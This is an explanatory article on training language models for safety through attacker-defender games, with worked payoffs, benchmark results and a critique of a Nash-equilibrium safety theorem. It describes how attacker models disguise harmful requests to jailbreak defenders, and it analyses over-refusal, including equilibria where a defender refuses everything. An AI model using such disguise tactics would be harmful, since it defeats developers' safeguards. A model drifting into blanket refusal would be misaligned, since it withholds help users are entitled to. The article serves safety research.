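# Game-theoretic training of language models for alignment: attacker-defender games and cooperative methods

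## What does it mean to treat alignment as a game?

Game-theoretic alignment training is a family of methods in which a language model learns to be safe and useful by interacting with other models. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend, which includes helping with ordinary requests and declining to assist with serious harm. In most alignment training, one model learns while everything around it stays fixed. In game-theoretic methods, other models take part and usually learn during the same training run. For example, one model may write prompts that make another misbehave, or two models may work on an answer together.

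Researchers describe these situations with terms from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. The games build on ordinary training, so we start with the mathematics of a single learning model.

### Training one model

The model under training is the *policy*. It receives a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. A judge scores the response. The judge may be a classifier, a second language model with grading instructions, or a reward model, which is a network that imitates human ratings. Training then updates $\theta$ to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts.

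Pushing the score as high as possible goes wrong, because a judge is accurate only on text that resembles its own training data. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

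The first term is the average score $r$ over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the copy from which training began. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy where the judge is accurate and also stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

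This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, which takes too much computation, so practical algorithms approximate the solution.

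Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, is one such algorithm. The policy generates a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

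The *advantage* $A_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response's reward exceeds its group's average. The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the response's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The original version works token by token. The shorter form above follows *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to train an attacker and a defender.

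Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the judge's scores contribute nothing to the update. In the games below, an attacker therefore learns nothing from the scores when all its attempts fail equally.

GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, estimates the baseline with a separate value network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves memory by dropping this network but often needs many more samples per prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per prompt. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also drop the KL term.

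Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from comparisons instead of scores. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The exact solution above ties each reward to the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so Rafailov and colleagues put that ratio in the reward's place. The expensive rescaling term cancels, and what remains is a loss to minimise:

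$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $h_\theta$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The average is over a dataset of such comparisons, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

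The original DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new mistakes the model makes as it changes. Online variants sample fresh pairs from the current model and have a judge compare them. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) chose an online variant for safety training because they considered language-model judges better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one accurately.

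### When another model is learning too

The prompts $\mathcal{D}$ and the reward $r$ stand still in all of the above. Paulus and colleagues let the prompts move. Their method, AdvGame, starts from a *seed prompt* $s$, a plain request of class $c$, either harmful or benign. An *attacker* model $\rho$ rewrites the seed as a new prompt $x$, and the *defender* $\pi$, the model they are aligning, answers it. The defender's objective becomes

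$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\xi,\;x\sim\rho(\cdot\mid c,s),\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R_{\mathrm{def}}(c,s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\xi$ is the distribution of seeds. The attacker maximises an expression of the same shape with its own reward, $R_{\mathrm{att}}$, and its own reference model. Compared with the ordinary objective the change looks small: $x$ now comes from $\rho$. But $\rho$ changes in response to the defender, and its reward depends on answers that the defender writes. Each model sits inside the other's average.

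Treating alignment as a game makes the training score harder to interpret. A rising defender score may reflect a better defender or a weaker attacker, and only a test outside the game can show which. Training may also fail to converge, since every update to one model changes the problem the other is solving. The advantage is that the defender gets a steady supply of prompts aimed at its current weaknesses, which no fixed dataset can provide.

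In theory, the defender's ideal behaviour does not depend on the attacker. Paulus and colleagues point out that if one could choose the answer to every prompt separately, the best answer to each would be the same whoever sent it. But a real network uses one set of parameters for all prompts and trains for a limited time, so the attacker influences the defender's behaviour through the prompts it supplies for training.

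A model's reward can also depend on another model's behavior. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WaltzRL, a method in which one model advises another on its draft answer. The adviser's reward includes how much the other model's score improves after revision. The same advice can therefore earn the adviser a point early in training and nothing later, when the first drafts are already good.

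### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game has players, strategies and payoffs. Here the players are models. A player's strategy is its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible output text given the input text. Its payoff is its average reward.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers a compact example in its scoring rules. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses *self-play*, meaning that one model plays both attacker and defender. The defender gains a point for a harmless reply and loses one for a harmful reply. It also gains a point for choosing correctly whether to refuse or answer, and loses one for choosing wrongly. With both rewards set to 1, and assuming that any answer to a harmful prompt is harmful, the defender's payoffs are as follows.

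| | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender answers** | −2 | +2 |
| **Defender refuses** | +2 | 0 |

The attacker's payoff is the negative of each entry. The zero comes from a refusal that was harmless (+1) but uncalled for (−1).

In a still simpler version of the game, the attacker chooses the column and disguises prompts so well that the defender cannot tell harmful ones from benign ones. (In Self-RedTeam itself, the seed prompts fix the mixture and the attacker only rewrites them.) A player's *best response* is the strategy that earns it the most against a given strategy of the other player. If every prompt is harmful, the defender's best response is to refuse everything. The attacker then does better with benign prompts, because it loses nothing instead of 2. The defender's best response to benign prompts is to always answer, and the attacker's best response to that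 is to send harmful prompts again, which restarts the cycle.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies at which this circling stops, because no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey from August 2026, give the condition for any number of players:

$$U_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i$$

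Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $\pi_{-i}^*$ is the other players' equilibrium strategies. In the table's game, the equilibrium condition holds only when both players randomize. The attacker sends harmful prompts one third of the time, and the defender answers one third of the time. The defender averages 2/3 of a point, and this average stays the same if either player alone changes strategy.

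In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower responds to it. The leader therefore picks the strategy that gives it the best outcome given the follower's best response. Wen and colleagues model the attacker as the leader, and the defender replies after reading the prompt. The defender's score then depends on how well it can recognise what it is reading. A defender that identifies every prompt correctly scores 2 points each time, compared with 2/3 for one that is completely fooled.

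Exact equilibria generally can't be found for models that can write any text, so Wen and colleagues approximate them. They freeze the attacker while GRPO trains the defender, then freeze the defender and train the attacker, and repeat. Paulus and colleagues update both models together. Both approaches are *co-training*, in which the models learn during the same run and adapt to each other. Whether such training counts as sequential depends partly on how it is described. The attacker goes first within a single exchange, but Cai and colleagues classify attacker-defender methods as "synchronous interaction" and keep the leader-follower label for other work, such as a method in which the language model leads and its reward model follows.

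### Opposed, shared and overlapping rewards

Self-RedTeam's core is a *zero-sum game*, in which the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Liu and colleagues add side rewards for correct formatting and for rewrites that keep the seed's original intent, so the complete reward is not exactly zero-sum.

The *shared-reward game*, in which all players receive the same reward, is at the other extreme. Cai and colleagues place Anyprefer near this end. In this method, a target model and a judge model produce preference data together under a shared objective. The players' interests don't conflict, but a common score does not show which model was responsible for it. WaltzRL is similar but not a pure case, since its two models have separate rewards that do not compete.

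Some games fall between these extremes, with rewards that partly overlap. Game theorists call any game whose payoffs need not be exact opposites a *general-sum game*, and AdvGame is one by design. Paulus and colleagues considered giving the attacker the negative of the defender's reward, but the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to deflect a harmful request. Instead, they reward the attacker when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a benign one. Gibberish then earns neither model a reward, so both do better when the reply is coherent, even though they still conflict over how to treat the request.

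Published surveys divide the field differently. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, group the work into games for testing language models, game-theoretic training methods, and models of AI's effects on society. Cai and colleagues sort alignment work by three problems: diverse preferences, priorities among objectives, and change over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) splits self-play methods into "asymmetric co-evolution" and "multi-agent evolution" frameworks. Cai and colleagues concede that the game framing is looser in some areas than in others, with stronger formal guarantees for learning from preferences than for many studies of social interaction, simulation and long-term evolution.

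### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Because scores inside a game are hard to interpret, researchers test the finished defender with separate measures. *Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful response, so lower is safer. Researchers measure *over-refusal* as the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues give the example "How can I steal someone's heart?", which a model may refuse because of the word "steal".

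It is easy to perfect either the attack success rate or the over-refusal rate alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, while one that answers everything never over-refuses but complies with direct harmful requests. Reducing one rate often raises the other. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that adding a separate safety filter, which replaces any flagged reply with a refusal, cut unsafe replies but increased over-refusal. Lowering both rates is a stronger result. WaltzRL reduced unsafe replies from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, and over-refusals from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. These figures are for the two models working together, since the adviser stays in place after training.

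Even taken together, the two rates depend on which attacks and which judge are used. A model with a low attack success rate on a fixed list of prompts may still fail against an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker adjusts to the particular model under test. Judges also differ in strictness. During training, Wen and colleagues count replies that their classifier labels "controversial" as harmful, though a more lenient judge would accept them. By default, they also use that classifier both to supply the training reward and to grade the result, so a defender that had learned to exploit the classifier's errors would look safe on the test. Their comparison of the classifier's verdicts with those of GPT-4o, a model from a different developer, is a useful check on this problem.

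## How can one model learn safety by attacking itself?

Self-RedTeam, the self-play method whose scoring rules appeared above, grew out of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. At first, people wrote the attacks by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 of them in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

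### From a fixed target to a moving one

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to attack a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Given only a short prompt, the attacker wrote half a million questions, 3.7% of which drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for each offensive reply, with a KL penalty for drifting from its starting point. Under the weakest penalty they tried, the share of questions that drew offensive replies rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive. 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well.

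An attacker trained against a target that never changes is rewarded for repeating itself, because an attack that works once keeps working. Developers can repair the target and then attack it again, which Liu and colleagues describe as standard practice. But each side lags behind the other, since each attacker practises on a model that the next repair will replace, and each repair covers only the attacks already found. Perez and colleagues had suggested training the attacker and target jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake data while another learns to detect it.

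Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, turned this idea into a zero-sum game played over several turns of conversation. Their method keeps a population of attackers and a population of defenders. In each iteration, it trains a new attacker against a weighted mixture of the existing defenders, and a new defender against a weighted mixture of the attackers. It then plays old and new models against each other, records the payoffs in a table, and solves that table for new mixture weights. Old attackers can stay in the mixture, which helps keep a new defender from forgetting how to handle them. New models also earn a bonus for producing text that differs in meaning from the rest of the population's. Ma and colleagues added this bonus because an attacker trained against a fixed defender had lost variety, with 54.7% of its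 prompts about stealing and another 23.1% about killing.

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, use a single attacker $\mu$ and a single defender $\pi$. Their method, GPO, has the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\Big]$$

For safety training, $r$ is the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply is safe. The diversity term $R_{\mathrm{div}}$ is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning. The defender is trained to raise the whole expression and the attacker to lower it, so the attacker learns to write new kinds of prompts that draw unsafe replies. In each round, each model trains against the previous round's version of the other.

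The diversity term is necessary because the attacker would otherwise do best by always sending the prompt with the lowest safety score. The average score over several prompts can't be lower than that. GPO's safety reward also fails to give the defender a direct reason to answer harmless questions.

### One exchange, step by step

Ma's and Zheng's groups trained separate attackers and defenders. In Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, one model plays both roles.

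1. The model receives a seed prompt and an instruction to act as the attacker. Benign seeds resemble harmful ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking for a program that deletes government files, and its benign counterpart, a program that reads public ones.
2. The model reasons in a private section of its output and then rewrites the seed. It should disguise a harmful seed without losing the harmful intent, and make a benign seed look suspicious without making it harmful.
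3. The same model, now under the defender's instruction, receives only the rewritten prompt. It sees neither the seed nor the attacker's reasoning. It also reasons privately before it replies.
4. The judge reads the rewritten prompt and the reply, without either side's reasoning, and assigns three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
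5. A fixed rule turns the labels into rewards for both roles.
6. One update changes the shared parameters, using what the model wrote in both roles.

The attacker rewrites only half of the prompts. The other half go straight to the defender, so that it also practises on plain requests.

The table adds two kinds of reply to the payoffs in the previous section. Both rewards that Liu and colleagues define are again set to 1.

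| Prompt, as the judge labels it | Defender's reply | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

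Suppose the attacker rewrites the harmful seed about deleting government files but keeps its intent, so the judge labels the prompt harmful. If the defender refuses, it earns 2 and the attacker loses 2. If the disguise works and the defender writes the program, the defender loses 2 and the attacker earns 2. The defender could also respond harmlessly without refusing, for example by explaining how to report a weakness in a government system. That reply earns 0, so the scoring favours a flat refusal, although many developers would prefer the reply.

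With the benign seed about reading public files, the attacker makes the request sound suspicious, but the judge still labels it benign. A defender that recognizes this and writes the program earns 2. If the defender refuses, both earn 0, which is the attacker's best possible score on a prompt that stays benign. Benign seeds keep constant refusal from being the defender's best strategy, as it would be if every prompt were harmful.

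The attacker has an incentive to slip harmful content into benign seeds, because it can earn 2 points from a harmful prompt but never more than 0 from a benign one. If it did this often enough, the defender would again see mostly harmful prompts. The faithfulness reward counters this incentive by adding to the attacker's score when the judge's label for the rewritten prompt matches the seed's type, and subtracting from it when they differ. If this reward is also 1, a faithful benign rewrite that gets refused earns the attacker 0 + 1 = 1, and an unfaithful rewrite that gets a harmful answer earns 2 − 1 = 1, so cheating no longer earns more. Both roles also receive a small reward for keeping their reasoning and final text in separate, correctly marked sections.

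### Updating one model in two roles

Self-RedTeam learns with REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, needs no value network. For each token $t$ that the model wrote in role $P$, the algorithm computes an advantage and then normalises it:

$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})},\qquad \hat A_{P,t}=\frac{A_{P,t}-\mathrm{mean}(A_P)}{\mathrm{std}(A_P)}$$

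Here $R_P$ is the role's total reward, and the sum is the penalty for drifting from the reference model over the rest of the text. The update clips probability ratios as GRPO does, but its comparison group is everything the model wrote in the same role, so one response per prompt is enough.

Liu and colleagues found that normalising the two roles' rewards separately was critical for a single model to learn from opposite rewards. The reason may be that each role then learns most from its unusual results, even when one side is winning nearly every game. Suppose the defender refuses three harmful prompts and complies with a fourth. Its rewards are 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the attacker's are −2, −2, −2 and 2. If we pool all eight numbers, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so every win counts as +1 and every loss as −1. If we normalise each role separately, the one successful attack counts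 as +1.73 and each failed attack as only −0.58. The defender's one mistake likewise counts three times as much as each of its successes. Sharing parameters also has drawbacks, and a Llama model trained this way sometimes refused to write attacks.

The game's rewards are based on safety and refusal but not on answer quality. As a result, training on the game alone cut the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.9% to 21.0%. This benchmark measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4o's, with a correction for length.

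Liu and colleagues therefore add ordinary supervised training on 30,000 examples. Half of the prompts are benign requests from WildJailbreak, and half come from HelpSteer3, a general-purpose dataset. The starting model writes the answers itself, and in a separate session it writes reasoning that could have led to each one. Training on these examples moves the model back towards its original way of answering. The same Qwen model scored 38.1% with them, but it also became somewhat less safe. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts was 27.2% without the extra examples and 37.2% with them.

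### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and an "abliterated" copy of that Llama model, which has almost no tendency to refuse. They used 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half benign, as training prompts. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, was the judge. Each experiment took about two to four hours on four H200 graphics processors.

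The table shows percentages before and after training with the supervised examples included. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Model | Attack success, WildGuardTest (adversarial) | Attack success, WildJailbreak (adversarial) | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, WildJailbreak (adversarial benign) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.5 → 24.5 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 12.8 → 11.0 | 0.8 → 3.4 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
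| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.3 → 17.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 5.2 → 4.0 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.9 → 8.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 4.4 → 3.7 | 0.8 → 3.1 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 → 9.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 7.6 → 5.1 | 1.6 → 6.4 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 47.8 → 13.8 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.8 → 19.4 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

After training, attacks succeeded less often against every model. The abliterated model changed most strikingly: it began with almost no defences and ended close to the ordinary Llama model on WildJailbreak. But about half of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts still succeeded against the 3B and 7B Qwen models. These prompts are also a fairly easy test, because they come from a different part of the same dataset as the training seeds.

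The abstract reports safety improvements of "up to 95%". This figure appears to come from Llama's results on WildGuardTest's plain harmful prompts, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a relative reduction of 95% but a drop of only six percentage points. The 14B Qwen model's rate on the same prompts fell from 2.2% to zero, a 100% reduction. Llama's relative reduction on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts was smaller, at 68%, but the rate fell by 46 percentage points.

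Across nine measures of how well models handle harmful prompts, the average relative improvements were 33.4%, 39.5% and 44.7% for the Qwen models, from smallest to largest, and 45.2% for Llama. These averages are a better summary than the headline, but they aren't easy to interpret because they combine falls in attack success with rises in refusal rates that mostly started near 90% and had little room to grow.

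Over-refusal of harmless requests fell slightly on XSTest for the four ordinary models. But it rose for all five models on benign prompts made to look harmful, and the abliterated Llama model refused almost one in five of these. This is a little surprising, because the benign seeds were meant to train the models to handle such prompts.

Both Llama models' scores on AlpacaEval 2 also fell, by 13.5% and 17.1% in relative terms, while the Qwen models' scores held steady or improved. Liu and colleagues conclude that Qwen kept its ability to follow instructions, but the results in their appendix for IFEval are less favourable. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. The share of prompts on which a model met every instruction fell by between 6 and 9 percentage points for all four ordinary models. For Llama it fell from 77.3% to 69.3%. Scores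 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

WildGuard also graded several of the tests, so the model may have learned to exploit its errors, the same concern as in Wen and colleagues' work. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model again with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, but still used WildGuard for grading. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, lower than the 48.9% after training with WildGuard. If the gains had depended on WildGuard's mistakes, they should have shrunk. The two classifiers could still share some errors, but tests with adaptive attacks, which used other judges, also showed improvement.

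### What happened to the attacks

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a frozen defender, much as Perez's group had done, and saw a similar collapse, with attacks becoming steadily more alike in wording and meaning. Late in training, the attacker wrote about disinformation campaigns even when the seeds were about other subjects. Its attacks also matched the seed's type only about 60% of the time. The self-play attacker's attacks stayed varied throughout training.

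To test whether this variety extended beyond wording, Liu and colleagues took about 250 late attacks from each attacker and had GPT-4o assign each one to the closest of 35 known tactics. The attacker with the frozen target placed the request inside a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of its attacks. Liu and colleagues also calculated an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where $H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$ and $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $k$. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would score 4. The self-play attacker scored 4.6, and the attacker with the frozen target scored 1.9.

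The abstract also reports that self-play found attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity of meaning, but the baseline is the attacker that collapsed. In a separate comparison on the abliterated Llama model, self-play attacks were only about 4% more diverse than those the model wrote before any training. Self-play seems mainly to have preserved the existing variety, which is still useful because training against a frozen target quickly destroyed it.

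Liu and colleagues go further and call the attacks "genuinely novel". Their main evidence is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a given model. The untrained model's perplexity was 24.74 on the self-play attacks and 8.62 on a baseline set. They describe the baseline in the appendix as the untrained model's own attacks, but in the main text as the output of the attacker trained against a frozen defender. Either way, the self-play attacks are unlike what the model would have written at the start, but clumsy or garbled writing also raises perplexity. The tactic counts can't show whether the attacks are new, because GPT-4o had to choose from a list of known tactics.

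## What does a Nash equilibrium guarantee about safety?

Benchmarks cover only the attacks that someone thought to include. Liu and colleagues therefore also support self-play with a proof that, if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. However, the proof applies to a simpler game than the one they train on, and a model that refuses every request can also satisfy the guarantee.

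### The theorem and its proof

In the simplified game, the attacker writes a prompt $x$, the defender writes a reply $y$, and the judge gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe reply scores at least 0. Refusing always scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. Theorem 1 states that if $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium of this game, then

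$$r\big(x,\pi_D^*(x)\big)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every prompt }x$$

Liu and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but a direct proof is easier to follow. Let $V$ be the defender's average score at the equilibrium.

1. The defender could refuse everything and earn 0. At an equilibrium it cannot gain by switching strategy, so $V\ge 0$.
2. The attacker could send the same prompt $x$ every time. It cannot gain by switching either, so the defender must score at least $V$ on $x$.
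3. The defender therefore scores at least 0 on every prompt. An unsafe reply would score −1, so every reply is safe.

Liu and colleagues explain the theorem's limits in an appendix. The theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. It also covers only the core safety score, whereas the real training rewards include terms for formatting and for faithfulness to the seed prompt. Liu and colleagues treat these extra terms as constraints on the players. For example, a valid attacker must remain able to write benign prompts, and a valid defender must not refuse them. Training enforces the constraints through penalties, and stronger penalties bring the game closer to the constrained version.

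Liu and colleagues claim that the theorem applies "verbatim" to the constrained game, but this seems to need more justification. Step 1 relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones could take its place, but only if it can tell the two apart.

The training scores also differ from those in the theorem. With the harm and refusal rewards both set to 1, a harmful answer to a benign prompt earns −1 + 1 = 0, so a score of 0 no longer implies a safe reply. Making the harm reward larger than the refusal reward would fix this.

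### Testing the assumptions

In the theorem, a reply is "safe" if the judge gives it a score of at least 0. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a helpful one, that answer scores higher than a refusal, and an equilibrium defender may give it. Training with a second judge, as Liu and colleagues did, makes it less likely that one classifier's errors explain the gains, but the theorem requires a judge that makes no such errors.

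Step 2 also requires an attacker that can send any prompt. But a trained attacker starts from a seed, has to keep the seed's intent, and is penalized for drifting from its reference model. Paulus and colleagues accept this limit and aim only at natural-language attacks. Their results for AdvGame suggest that this limit matters. On their Qwen model, the success rate of PAIR, which refines readable prompts, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, while that of GCG, which can produce unreadable strings, fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. GCG also uses the model's internals, so the limit on the attacker may not explain the whole difference.

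If the defender's replies vary from one attempt to the next, the proof limits only the average score on each prompt, so some replies can still be unsafe. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts that are best refused, and the defender refuses them, so $V=0$. On another prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender gives a safe and helpful answer worth 1 half the time and an unsafe answer worth $-1$ the other half. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt. The defender gains nothing by improving its answers, because the attacker never sends the prompt. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet a user who sent the prompt would get an unsafe answer half the time.

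Finally, training has to converge. Liu and colleagues take the defender's rate of harmless replies, which settles near 100% during training, as a sign that the defender is approaching the safe region. But that rate was measured only against the attacker in training. PAIR still succeeded in 14.8%, 18.5% and 10.8% of attempts against the trained 3B, 7B and 14B Qwen models. At the theorem's equilibrium, PAIR would never succeed if the judge were perfect and the defender didn't vary its replies.

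### Why refusing everything can be an equilibrium

Even a perfect equilibrium might produce a useless model. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) considers a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that sends only malicious prompts, meaning prompts on which no safe reply scores above 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing strategy. The defender would score at most 0 by answering and might lose a point, and it would still refuse if the attacker sent other prompts.

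The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an ideal defender, which La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle. The oracle gives a safe reply to every malicious prompt and the most helpful safe answer to all other prompts. The paper describes constant refusal and the oracle as the lower and upper extremes of the defender's payoff, but the defender averages exactly 0 in both equilibria because the attacker sends only malicious prompts. The two defenders differ in how they answer the benign prompts that users send, so the game score cannot be used to tell which one training has produced.

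Refusing every prompt can be nearly optimal even when some of the attacker's prompts are harmless. La Malfa and colleagues prove that if two attackers differ in a fraction $\delta$ of their prompts, any given defender's average scores against them differ by at most $2\delta$. If an attacker sends malicious prompts 95% of the time, a defender that refuses everything scores at most 0.1 points below the best possible defender, so training gives it little incentive to change.

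### A worked example

The scoring that Liu and colleagues use in training reduces the incentive to refuse every prompt. When both rewards are set to 1, a refusal earns 2 points on a harmful prompt but 0 on a benign one, while a harmless answer to a benign prompt earns 2.

Now return to the attacker that disguises prompts so well that the defender cannot tell harmful from benign. Let $p$ be the share of harmful prompts, and assume that complying with one always produces a harmful answer. The defender's average rewards are

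$$\text{refuse all: } 2p+0(1-p)=2p,\qquad \text{comply with all: } -2p+2(1-p)=2-4p$$

The two are equal at $p=1/3$, and refusing everything is better above that share.

| Share of harmful prompts | Refuse all | Comply with all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | −1.2 |

Half of Self-RedTeam's seed prompts are harmful. If the attacker disguised them perfectly while keeping their intent, the defender would do best to refuse every rewritten prompt. Changing the sizes of the rewards would not help, because with a harm reward of $h$ and a refusal reward of $f$, refusing is better whenever the harmful share of prompts $p$ exceeds $f/(h+2f)$, which is always less than one half.

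Benign seeds still give the defender an incentive to learn to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. With an even mixture of the two, a defender that always tells them apart earns 2 points per prompt, while one that refuses everything earns 1. The incentive disappears only where the difference is impossible to detect.

The faithfulness reward keeps $p$ close to the share of harmful seeds. This helps stop the attacker from slipping harmful content into benign seeds, but it also discourages the attacker from exploiting a defender that refuses everything. Without the reward, the attacker could turn harmful seeds into benign prompts and raise its score from −2 to 0 each time, which would push $p$ down until answering became worthwhile for the defender again. If the faithfulness reward is 1, the attacker no longer gains by switching, because a faithful harmful prompt that the defender refuses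 scores −2 + 1 = −1 and an unfaithful benign one scores 0 − 1 = −1.

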